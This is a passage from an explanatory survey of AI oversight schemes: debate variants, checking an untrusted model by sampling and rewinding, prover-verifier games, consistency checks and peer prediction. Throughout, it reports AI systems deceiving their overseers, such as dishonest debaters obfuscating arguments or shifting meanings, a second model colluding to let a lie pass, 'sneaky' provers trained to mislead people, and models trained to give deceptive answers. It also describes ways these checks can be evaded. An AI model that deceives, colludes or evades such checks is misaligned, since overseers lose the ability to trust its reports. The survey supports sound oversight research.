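In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's estimates for the parts fit his earlier estimate for the whole. When they don't, Alice gains points if she named the direction of the error correctly and loses points if she named the wrong one. The stakes more than double each round, so catching Bob late outweighs all of Alice's earlier losses combined. If the stakes triple, for example, the first three rounds are worth a total of 13 points (1, 3 and 9), and the fourth is worth 27.

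Suppose Alice presents 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is very probably true, so his estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can always find estimates that she cannot tell from the truth on average.

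If Alice is honest and Bob lies about the main claim, he has to keep his estimates for the parts consistent with the lie. Eventually he gives an honest estimate or the person judges the last claim, and the mismatch earns Alice points. But this works only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the probability of the main claim. A conclusion that needs any two of three independent pieces of evidence to hold, each 90% likely, is 97% likely. A conclusion that needs all of ten independent steps to hold, each 90% likely, is only 35% likely. Bob can defeat a correct ten-step proof by casting slight doubt on every step.

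Completeness means that an honest Alice can win, and proving it requires assuming that she has a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer correctly. The proof of soundness, which means that Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice, doesn't need this assumption. The scheme therefore rejects true conclusions along with false ones when no stable argument exists.

The 2025 version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and they co-authored the 2026 revision. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability, whereas the earlier one used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims.

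A stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each human judgement, but someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the oracle more questions can't show this. Bowkis and colleagues raised the same difficulty about combining the parts of a task, and here independence is a condition of a theorem.

### Barnes's reservation

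In a comment on the 2025 post, Beth Barnes, who had led the 2020 experiments with Christiano, said she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive schemes. She had always seen the difficulty as telling long, fragile, honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. A scheme that rejects both is safe, but it doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She considers the stability requirement strong, since it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right.

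Irving agreed with her main comment. Jacob Pfau replied that the result should still matter to people who had thought obfuscation also threatened soundness. Barnes saw two remaining hopes, that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice or that a better scheme might recognise when the agents would know which part of an argument contained a flaw.

How much the 2025 result settles therefore depends on how many true conclusions have stable arguments. The bus-pass conclusion probably doesn't have one yet, because it relies on a single chain of steps from raw records to one figure. Analyses using different data and comparison groups could make the argument stable if their errors were independent.

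The proof also assumes that the agents are similar. Irving said in the same discussion that Bob needs to know what Alice knows, and that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't counter. Two copies of one model come closest to meeting this condition.

### Excluding sensitive arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler scheme for the same class of problems. Suppose the officer would accept late applicants as a comparison group if most of 99 published papers support such comparisons. Alice says that 66 do and names them. If the majority is in fact against her, at most 49 papers support the comparison, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. By checking one of the 66 at random, Bob has a chance of

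$$\frac{17}{66} \approx \frac{1}{4}$$

of catching a lie. He doesn't need to know which papers are the bad ones.

If Alice says only 50 papers support her, one false answer is enough to reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The scheme lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, which makes her lose immediately.

| Papers that Alice says support her | False answers needed to reverse the result | Chance that one check finds a false answer | Sensitivity |
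|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

Sensitivity here is one divided by the chance of finding a false answer. The general definition, called fractional block sensitivity, covers any agreed rule for combining the subclaims. Call a set $B$ of subclaims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them reverses her conclusion. Give each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight,

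$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive set } B.$$

Bob then picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i$ divided by the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive set, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so if the total is at most $\rho$, Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. In the example with 66 papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17. If the conclusion instead requires all $q$ subclaims to be true, the sensitivity is $q$, so long chains of necessary steps fail the test.

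After Bob picks a subclaim, Alice splits it the same way, and so on for $d$ levels until a person judges the remaining claim. The chance of following a lie all the way down is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, it is at least one in $4^3 = 64$. The full tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ small claims at the bottom.

One debate therefore usually misses the lie, and 64 debates catch it only about 63% of the time in the worst case. Catching it with 99% probability takes 293 debates, and 99.9% takes 439. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement here, but the agents would have to work through the whole tree.

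The proof treats the officer's answers as correct by definition, so an honest Alice never loses, and a single loss is enough to reject her claim. If the officer instead misjudged 1% of small claims at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. The officer would then need many more debates to tell an honest agent's loss rate of about 1% from a dishonest agent's rate of about 2.5%.

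### Stronger and weaker guarantees

In Li and colleagues' scheme, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other agent does. An honest Alice wins against every Bob, and given enough repetitions, a Bob who follows the rules almost certainly catches any dishonest Alice. He only has to calculate the sensitivity and draw a subclaim at random. A short program could do this for a simple rule such as a majority vote, so the scheme hardly needs a capable opponent.

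Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best reply to it. For every dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has a reply that works, but different strategies may need different replies. The proof constructs Bob's reply by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. Both agents keep changing during training, so a reply that worked against an earlier Alice may no longer work. Li and colleagues argue that training is more stable when honesty is dominant.

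The schemes also differ in which questions their guarantees cover. Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee: Bob does well on average over a given mix of questions, so the trained agents may still be dishonest on a small share of them. The sensitivity scheme has a worst-case guarantee, which applies to each question separately. An average-case guarantee may be good enough for a training signal, but the officer has one analysis in front of her, and it could be among the exceptions.

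Neither scheme helps with a true conclusion that has only sensitive arguments. Li and colleagues therefore improve the guarantee without answering Barnes's reservation. They also prove that no scheme can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, that is, if it can ask for judgements but knows nothing about how people reach them. Suppose every step of an argument has sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and every small claim is a different question. To reach the right verdict with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, Bob and the judge together need at least

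$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

answers from the oracle. With $\rho = 4$, three levels and a 10% error rate, that is 52. The count includes Bob's own predictions of human judgement, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the person judges one step but Bob goes through all of them.

The proof supposes that someone has checked fewer claims than this, then finds a set of claims that they were unlikely to check and whose answers, if all changed, would reverse the conclusion. Even seeing the whole tree doesn't help. Schemes for ordinary computations can get past such limits by using the code of the program that does the checking, but nobody has the code for a person's judgement. Li and colleagues leave open whether weaker knowledge about the judge would be enough.

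### How little of a debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses the demand on human judges' time. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must read to always reach the right verdict.

Suppose a calculation consists of $s$ simple logical operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the position of one that is wrong. The judge reads that position, Alice's result there and its two inputs, which takes

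$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a calculation with a million operations, that is about 23 bits. Twenty of them only say where to look.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to everything that debate can decide efficiently. They show that PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a short fixed hint for each input length, is exactly the class of problems for which the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of an $n$-bit input, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose at random what to read, with an error rate of up to a third, saves at most three bits.

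This result is a poor guide to the officer's workload. It again assumes agents with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. Reading a bit is also much easier than judging a claim. The officer could read the two percentages in a moment, but deciding whether the late applicants resemble the pass holders might take her a week.

### From proofs to language models

None of the papers behind these schemes reports an experiment with language models. Brown-Cohen and Irving said the biggest empirical question was how to design a training setup for prover-estimator debate, and suspected that the exact rules might be too restrictive for training. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists testing its predictions with language models as an open problem. The closest experiments are the short debates and trained critics described earlier, which don't use the recursive rules or scoring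 that the proofs depend on.

Those experiments also provide little evidence about how common obfuscation is. Irving said in the 2025 discussion that studies since 2020 had lacked the statistical power to detect it. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and a standard of very high reliability instead of a statistically significant gain over a baseline. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Such questions would test whether agents can find stable arguments where independent evidence is hard even to define.

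## One untrusted model checked by sampling and rewinding

The guarantees for recursive debate assume that Bob wants to catch Alice, but a lab that distrusts a model has little reason to trust a second copy of it. If Bob would rather see Alice win, he can dispute only true subclaims, and the officer will confirm every one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists three requirements for debate: two models of equal ability, incentives that make them really oppose each other, and one of them arguing for the truth.

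The alternative is to question a single agent, assume that it may lie, and leave all the checking to the judge. Computer scientists have studied such schemes since the 1980s as interactive proofs, in which a powerful "prover" (here, the agent) tries to convince a weaker "verifier" (the judge). Soundness has to hold against any agent, however capable, with no second agent to point out its mistakes.

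### Why the older proofs don't cover human judgement

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a single untrusted agent can convince a fast judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE, the class that debate also covers. The proof seems to make the second debater unnecessary, but only when the judge can look inside the computation, because it rewrites logic as arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes $xy$, and "x or y" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. These formulas also have values at other numbers, such as 15 and −7 at $x=3$ and $y=5$. The judge tests the agent's claims at random numbers of this kind. Two different formulas agree at only a few of them, so a lie that affects one case in a billion shows up at almost all of them.

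Suppose one step of the computation is the officer's judgement of whether a late applicant resembles a pass holder. She can judge a real applicant, who either owns a car or doesn't, but not one whose entry under "owns a car" is 3.

A proof relativises if it holds whatever oracle the parties consult, such as a person, a database or the web. Debate's PSPACE proof relativises, but Shamir's doesn't. Chen and colleagues cite the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reason is that a scheme can question a person, but there is no formula for her answers, so a proof can't assume they have any special structure. This objection to proofs that don't relativise doesn't apply where a program can do all the judging.

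Removing the opponent limits what the judge can check. In 2025 Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no scheme can efficiently check a single agent on every computation that consults an oracle. For example, a conclusion might depend on whether the number of "yes" answers among 10,000 is odd, so that a single false answer reverses it. A judge who checks 100 answers at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one, whereas in doubly-efficient debate the opponent, Bob, would find it for her.

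### Checking a random sample

Chen and her co-authors get round this result by restricting the computation. They call it $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change, which is close to the low sensitivity that recursive debate requires. If the agent claims a wrong result and lists the oracle answers that lead to it, more than a share $\varepsilon$ of that list must be false. The chance that $t$ random checks all miss the false entries is at most

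$$(1-\varepsilon)^t \le e^{-\varepsilon t}.$$

Suppose the bus-pass conclusion depends on 100,000 small judgements about whether a pass holder and a late applicant are similar enough to compare. The agent predicts the officer's answer to each. The conclusion would still hold if 1,000 predictions were wrong, so $\varepsilon$ is 1%. If the conclusion is false, 180 random checks have at most a one in six chance of missing every wrong prediction. She would need the same 180 checks for ten million pairs if $\varepsilon$ were still 1%.

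The agent could still cheat by changing its list once it knows which entries the judge will check, or by drawing a conclusion that the list doesn't support. In one version of the scheme, the agent first sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which would no longer match if any entry changed. It then proves that the listed answers lead to the conclusion. The older methods work here because the list replaces the officer, so no oracle remains. Finally, the agent reveals the entries that the judge picks. This version takes $2/\varepsilon$ questions, or 200 in the example, and is sound only if the agent can't break the cryptography.

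Another version needs no cryptography and works even if the untrusted model has unlimited computing power, but the number of questions grows with each layer of questions that depends on earlier answers. For example, the officer's view of an applicant's job history might determine which pairs to compare.

*How to Avoid Debate* also tries restricting the oracle instead of the computation. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, it has a value at 3, and the judge needs to ask it only one question. A standard construction extends a database to such a polynomial, but no such construction exists for a person's judgement.

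We don't yet know how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement where people judge, because a result that changes with a few human answers means little anyway. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority. This protects against occasional mistakes, but it doesn't make a long chain of reasoning quick to check. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 judgements all being right, and 101 people answer each. Changing as few as 51 of the 101,000 answers can reverse one majority, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.05% and the judge would need some 3,600 checks, which is more work than having one person make the original 1,000 judgements.

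### Rewinding the agent

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography with control over the machine that runs the agent. The agent works out its list but doesn't send it. Whenever the judge wants an entry, she restores the agent to its state just after it finished the list and asks for that entry alone. Even if a dishonest agent never made a list, it would give a definite answer to each possible question from the saved state. Together, those answers amount to a list that it can't adapt to the judge's other questions. Using separate copies that can't communicate would constrain an agent in a similar way.

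The number of questions to the officer is again of order $1/\varepsilon$, however many layers the computation has. With the 180 checks at $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the procedure accepts a false result at most one time in three, counting the other ways it can go wrong. Running it 13 times, with the agent restored to its initial state before each run, brings this below one in a million and takes 2,340 questions. The judge has to process a description of the computation once. After that, her work on each input hardly depends on the computation's size, and an honest agent's work grows only in proportion to that size.

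The saved state must include the agent's source of random numbers, and the agent must have no memory outside that state, such as a message it left on a website. A lab that runs the model in a closed virtual machine can meet these conditions. The council officer reaches the agent through a company's website and can't check whether anyone has met them.

Guan's team measured how many classifier calls it takes to check a computation on handwritten digits. They used a small classifier that sees only six pixels, like the judge in Irving and colleagues' 2018 work. Each computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and tested whether most of them counted as, say, a 5. The number of views ranged from 256 to $2^{26}$, about 67 million. For 50 images, the median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32, so nearly a third of the classifier's answers could change without altering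 the result. Checking took about 76 calls (the median was between 74 and 80 at every size), with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. Evaluating the largest computation directly takes all 67 million calls.

The saving in time was smaller. The judge was faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million views, and the agent took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. But the classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance, which made direct evaluation unusually fast. If each answer came from a person or a large model, the judge would save time on much smaller computations.

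The example is also easier than the tasks the scheme is meant for. Guan and her co-authors point out that a judge can find out how a majority votes by sampling about 76 views herself, without an agent. The agent is needed when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and this one did neither. The researchers also picked images whose results were robust, and they did not count the work of saving and restoring the agent. Restoring a large model means copying its state every time.

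Two further assumptions limit both schemes. The judge must have a full description of the computation, even if it is too long for her to carry out. For the bus passes, this would be a written procedure for getting from the records and her judgements to the four-point figure. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks that nobody can describe in this way. As in recursive debate, the proofs treat human judgements as correct by definition, so the officer's mistakes could make an honest agent fail.

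### A person who can make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues build such mistakes into the scheme by treating a person's exchange with one model as an interactive proof. The person fixes the claim and a way of checking it before she questions the agent. Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and $c$ the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

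$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

She starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by $\bar q$ after each pass, and rejects the claim after any failure. She accepts the claim once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest probability of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. This limit holds however the agent adapts its answers to her questions.

In Zhang's example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. The organiser draws one requirement at random and compares the entries with the original records. If only one requirement fails, she has a 1% chance of drawing it. With $c = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each pass raises the score by less than 1%, so she needs 332 passes to reach 20. If she only has time for 20 checks, the score reaches about 1.2.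 More time wouldn't solve the problem, because she can also fail a true claim by mistake, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all 332 checks is $0.9^{332}$, which is practically zero.

Stronger checks make the scheme workable. In another example, a correct check exposes a false claim 80% of the time, and the reviewer carries out about 98% of checks correctly. Using any fixed number of checks from 2 to 11 then keeps false acceptance below 10% and false rejection below 20%. Fewer checks would let through too many false claims, and more would reject too many true ones.

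Some mathematical claims have checks of this strength. To test whether a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, one can choose a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. In a worked example with equal total effort, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3% with five of these tests and at most 6.2% with multiplying the matrices by hand, because a person may make a mistake in the longer calculation. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is, and halving the assumed burden of the long calculation lowers its limit to 3.4%.

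The officer may ask follow-up questions about anything that looks suspicious, but only the random checks have a known chance of exposing an error. If only half the rounds include a random check, she needs about twice as many rounds. She would also need a complete list of requirements for the bus-pass conclusion, each of which she can check against records. "The late applicants resemble the pass holders" is not a requirement she can check that way.

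Nobody has tested the scheme with people, but Zhang's team analysed exchanges between language models. Most of the exchanges came from *Trust but Verify* (2026). The agent answered a multiple-choice question and listed subclaims, which a second model, the judge, accepted, rejected or challenged. The table gives the share of initial answers that the judge accepted unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and the other questions come from Humanity's Last Exam.

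| Agent / judge | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 4% | 54% |
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 73% |

On the harder questions, Haiku's acceptance was not a useful sign of whether Sonnet was right. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to a GPQA question, Haiku accepted the answer in 6% of cases, and in 9% when they also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model.

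These judges made no random checks and kept no evidence score, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. *Trust but Verify* also describes a stricter judge, told to challenge by default and to target the weakest subclaim. This judge may expose more errors than random checks do, but an agent can defeat it by placing the error where the argument looks strong.

### Training models to give checkable answers

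Prover-verifier games, an earlier line of work, train the agent to give answers that are easier to check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced them with small examples. In one, the judge had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. Through training alone, the agent learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the judge learned to look there. When there was no plus, the agent sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the judge rejected it.

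Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They told a large model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded it for correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky, and rewarded it more if a small judge model found the solutions convincing. They then retrained the judge on solutions from all earlier rounds and repeated the process. The sneaky role gives the games an opponent, but only during training, and the games need an answer key to label wrong solutions for the judge.

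As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had served as judge. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the training also produced a model that was better at misleading people. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder for people to follow, but accuracy was about 80%, compared with 60% with the game. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

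Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by training one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in checkable form without changing the answer. If the original answer was wrong, a convincing rewrite lowered the second model's reward. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after it, while a model trained on the ordinary game reached 22.3%. Part of that difference may be because the ordinary game gave its model no room to reason before writing the proof. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

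## Consistency checks and schemes without a judge of the answer

Without a written procedure for the bus-pass analysis, the officer can't check it by sampling and rewinding, but she may still notice when the agent's answers contradict each other. Suppose the agent reports that 52% of pass holders found work and, in separate sessions, reports 45% for those under 30 and 49% for everyone else. The overall share must lie between the shares for the two age groups, so at least one figure is wrong, and she can send the analysis back without knowing which. Such schemes are listed on the grid as having no judge beyond agreement among answers.

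A consistency check needs a rule that always holds. The same test would be unsound for the four-point effect, because if pass holders and late applicants differ in age, the overall difference between them can be larger than the difference within either age group.

### A sure profit from inconsistent forecasts

Researchers often try these checks on forecasts, because nobody can grade a forecast before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and, in a separate session, gives 0.5 to the event not happening. If 70p and 50p are therefore its fair prices for bets that pay £1, a bettor can sell it both bets for £1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the bettor keeps 20p whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can guarantee a profit exactly when no probability distribution fits all the forecasts.

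Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the profit to measure inconsistency. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$ and $b_i$ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens under outcome $j$, and 0 if not. The largest profit the bettor can guarantee per unit staked is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

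In the example, the bettor stakes half a unit against each event and makes 0.10. To make its forecasts consistent, the model would have to lower each one by the same amount, from 0.7 to 0.6 and from 0.5 to 0.4.

### Chess engines, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such rules for models whose individual decisions nobody can grade. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so it shouldn't change the rating. In 200,000 such positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate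 of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the move Leela had recommended.

Serious failures were rare, but a search that repeatedly altered positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

Language models of the time contradicted themselves much more often. In 11% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Telling the model to consider both questions together cut this to 3%, but its answers to paraphrases of the same question then diverged slightly more often. Of 1,560 defendants, GPT-3.5 denied bail to 78 whom it would have released if their criminal record had been worse.

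### Whether consistent forecasts are accurate

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether forecasters that contradict themselves are less accurate. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Across ten checks, inconsistency and Brier score had a correlation of 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. A check on conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so a single check can be misleading. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

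Forcing the forecasts to agree helped much less. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the sure profit on one check, the model became more consistent on that check, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation check but fails the check on conditional probabilities, because the chance of $P$ times the chance of $Q$ given $P$ should equal the chance of both, and $0.5 \times 0.5$ is 0.25, not 0.5.

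Newer models still contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 of them 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return, in separate sessions. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent answers ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More consistent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Random variation explained little of the inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time.

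When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. A model that sees related questions together can make its answers consistent, so an overseer who wants to expose contradictions should ask each question to a separate copy of the model or rewind the model between questions.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried to repair inconsistent forecasts without losing accuracy. They took forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search, generated related questions for each, and trained a smaller model to revise all the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. The table gives changes from the original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements.

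| Method | Brier score | Forecasts that should total 1 | Events that imply each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model did best partly because it could read the reasoning. Without the reasoning, its improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. It had also learned from the outcomes of earlier events, and an overseer without the correct answers has nothing equivalent to learn from.

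### Cross-examining a debater

In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous phrases. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent disputes the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each count is defensible alone because "between" can include the endpoints, but together they count 5 twice.

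Cross-examination prevents this. The opponent may question a second copy of the debater that has not seen the later exchange. This copy doesn't know which count is in dispute, so when asked whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says no, the second count is wrong. If it says yes, the opponent can ask the same about the first count and show that the ranges overlap. If the debater later gives a different meaning, the opponent shows the judge both answers. The judge reads only the quoted answers, however long the questioning was.

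An agent defending the bus-pass analysis might claim that late applicants had the same work history as pass holders, and that their employment rate was four points lower. The first claim could be true of all late applicants, and the second true only of those who stayed in town. A copy of the agent would have to say at the start whether "late applicants" includes people who moved.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The number of steps in such a check may multiply each time the question gets a little longer, and the proof may be far too long for anyone to read. Ordinary debate can't cover these questions because the debaters may need to discuss objects too large to describe exactly to the judge, which lets them shift their meaning. With cross-examination,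 the copy can answer a question about any single detail, and its answers don't depend on how the debate went. Together, these answers amount to one enormous proof that the debater can't revise. The opponent finds two details that don't fit together and shows the judge only those.

This again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and an opponent who can predict the copy's answers. Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, since an opponent can force a debater to be consistent and still not know where its argument is wrong. Training may also be unstable, because a debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while matching its own copies, and the researchers suspected that this game has no equilibrium. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers designed a version for people in which the debate goes back to the earlier round and the debater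 commits to an answer there. This version depends on both sides acting in good faith.

### Choosing the labels that fit together best

Unsupervised elicitation uses agreement among answers to train a model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled examples, such as solutions to school mathematics problems, and look for the set of "true" and "false" labels that fits together best. They score a set of labels by

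$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a pretrained model gives to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$, $I$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. Labels that were all "true" would also be easy to predict, so contradictions lower the score. The search begins with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

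Models trained this way nearly matched models trained on correct labels, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% on the mathematics and 90.9% against 92.0% on common misconceptions. They scored 68.0% at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels. The team, mostly at Anthropic, also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. On average it matched one trained on the company's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model scored the two assistants, so this comparison still depends on a judge.

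The method can find only concepts that the pretrained model already uses. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a similar condition in its theory, that the pretrained model must approximate well whatever produced the data.

A model may also have a concept that fits the examples better than truth does. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of related methods on harder datasets. When the text mentioned a character agreeing with one of two mathematics solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even when prompted to judge factual correctness. They were also about as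 confident on matters of political opinion as on arithmetic.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods when they have no correct labels to compare against. The tests did not include the exact search the Anthropic team used, but they included a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

### Paying for what an answer reveals about others

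Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers use it to reward honest reports that nobody can verify. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer a question. A weaker model, the "expert", estimates how likely one of them was to give its answer, $A_t$, and then estimates again after reading another model's answer, $A_s$. The writer of $A_s$ earns

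$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

The reward is about 1.1 if the estimate rises from 20% to 60%, and about −0.7 if it falls from 20% to 10%. The expert never decides which answer is correct. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess what others will say about it, including their mistakes, while a false or empty answer reveals less.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training with a direct judge of 7 billion parameters worked less well. In separate tests of whether scores identify deceptive models, direct judges did worse than guessing against models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than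 a hundredfold.

The result is encouraging for supervision across a capability gap, but three of the four models that supplied training answers were not instructed to deceive, so it doesn't show what happens when most of the models mislead. The theory has a similar limit, because it doesn't cover models that lie together. It shows that when models share background beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, in which no model gains by lying alone, and no other equilibrium gives higher rewards. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) gives the same kind of guarantee for a method in which different models score an answer and are rewarded for agreeing.

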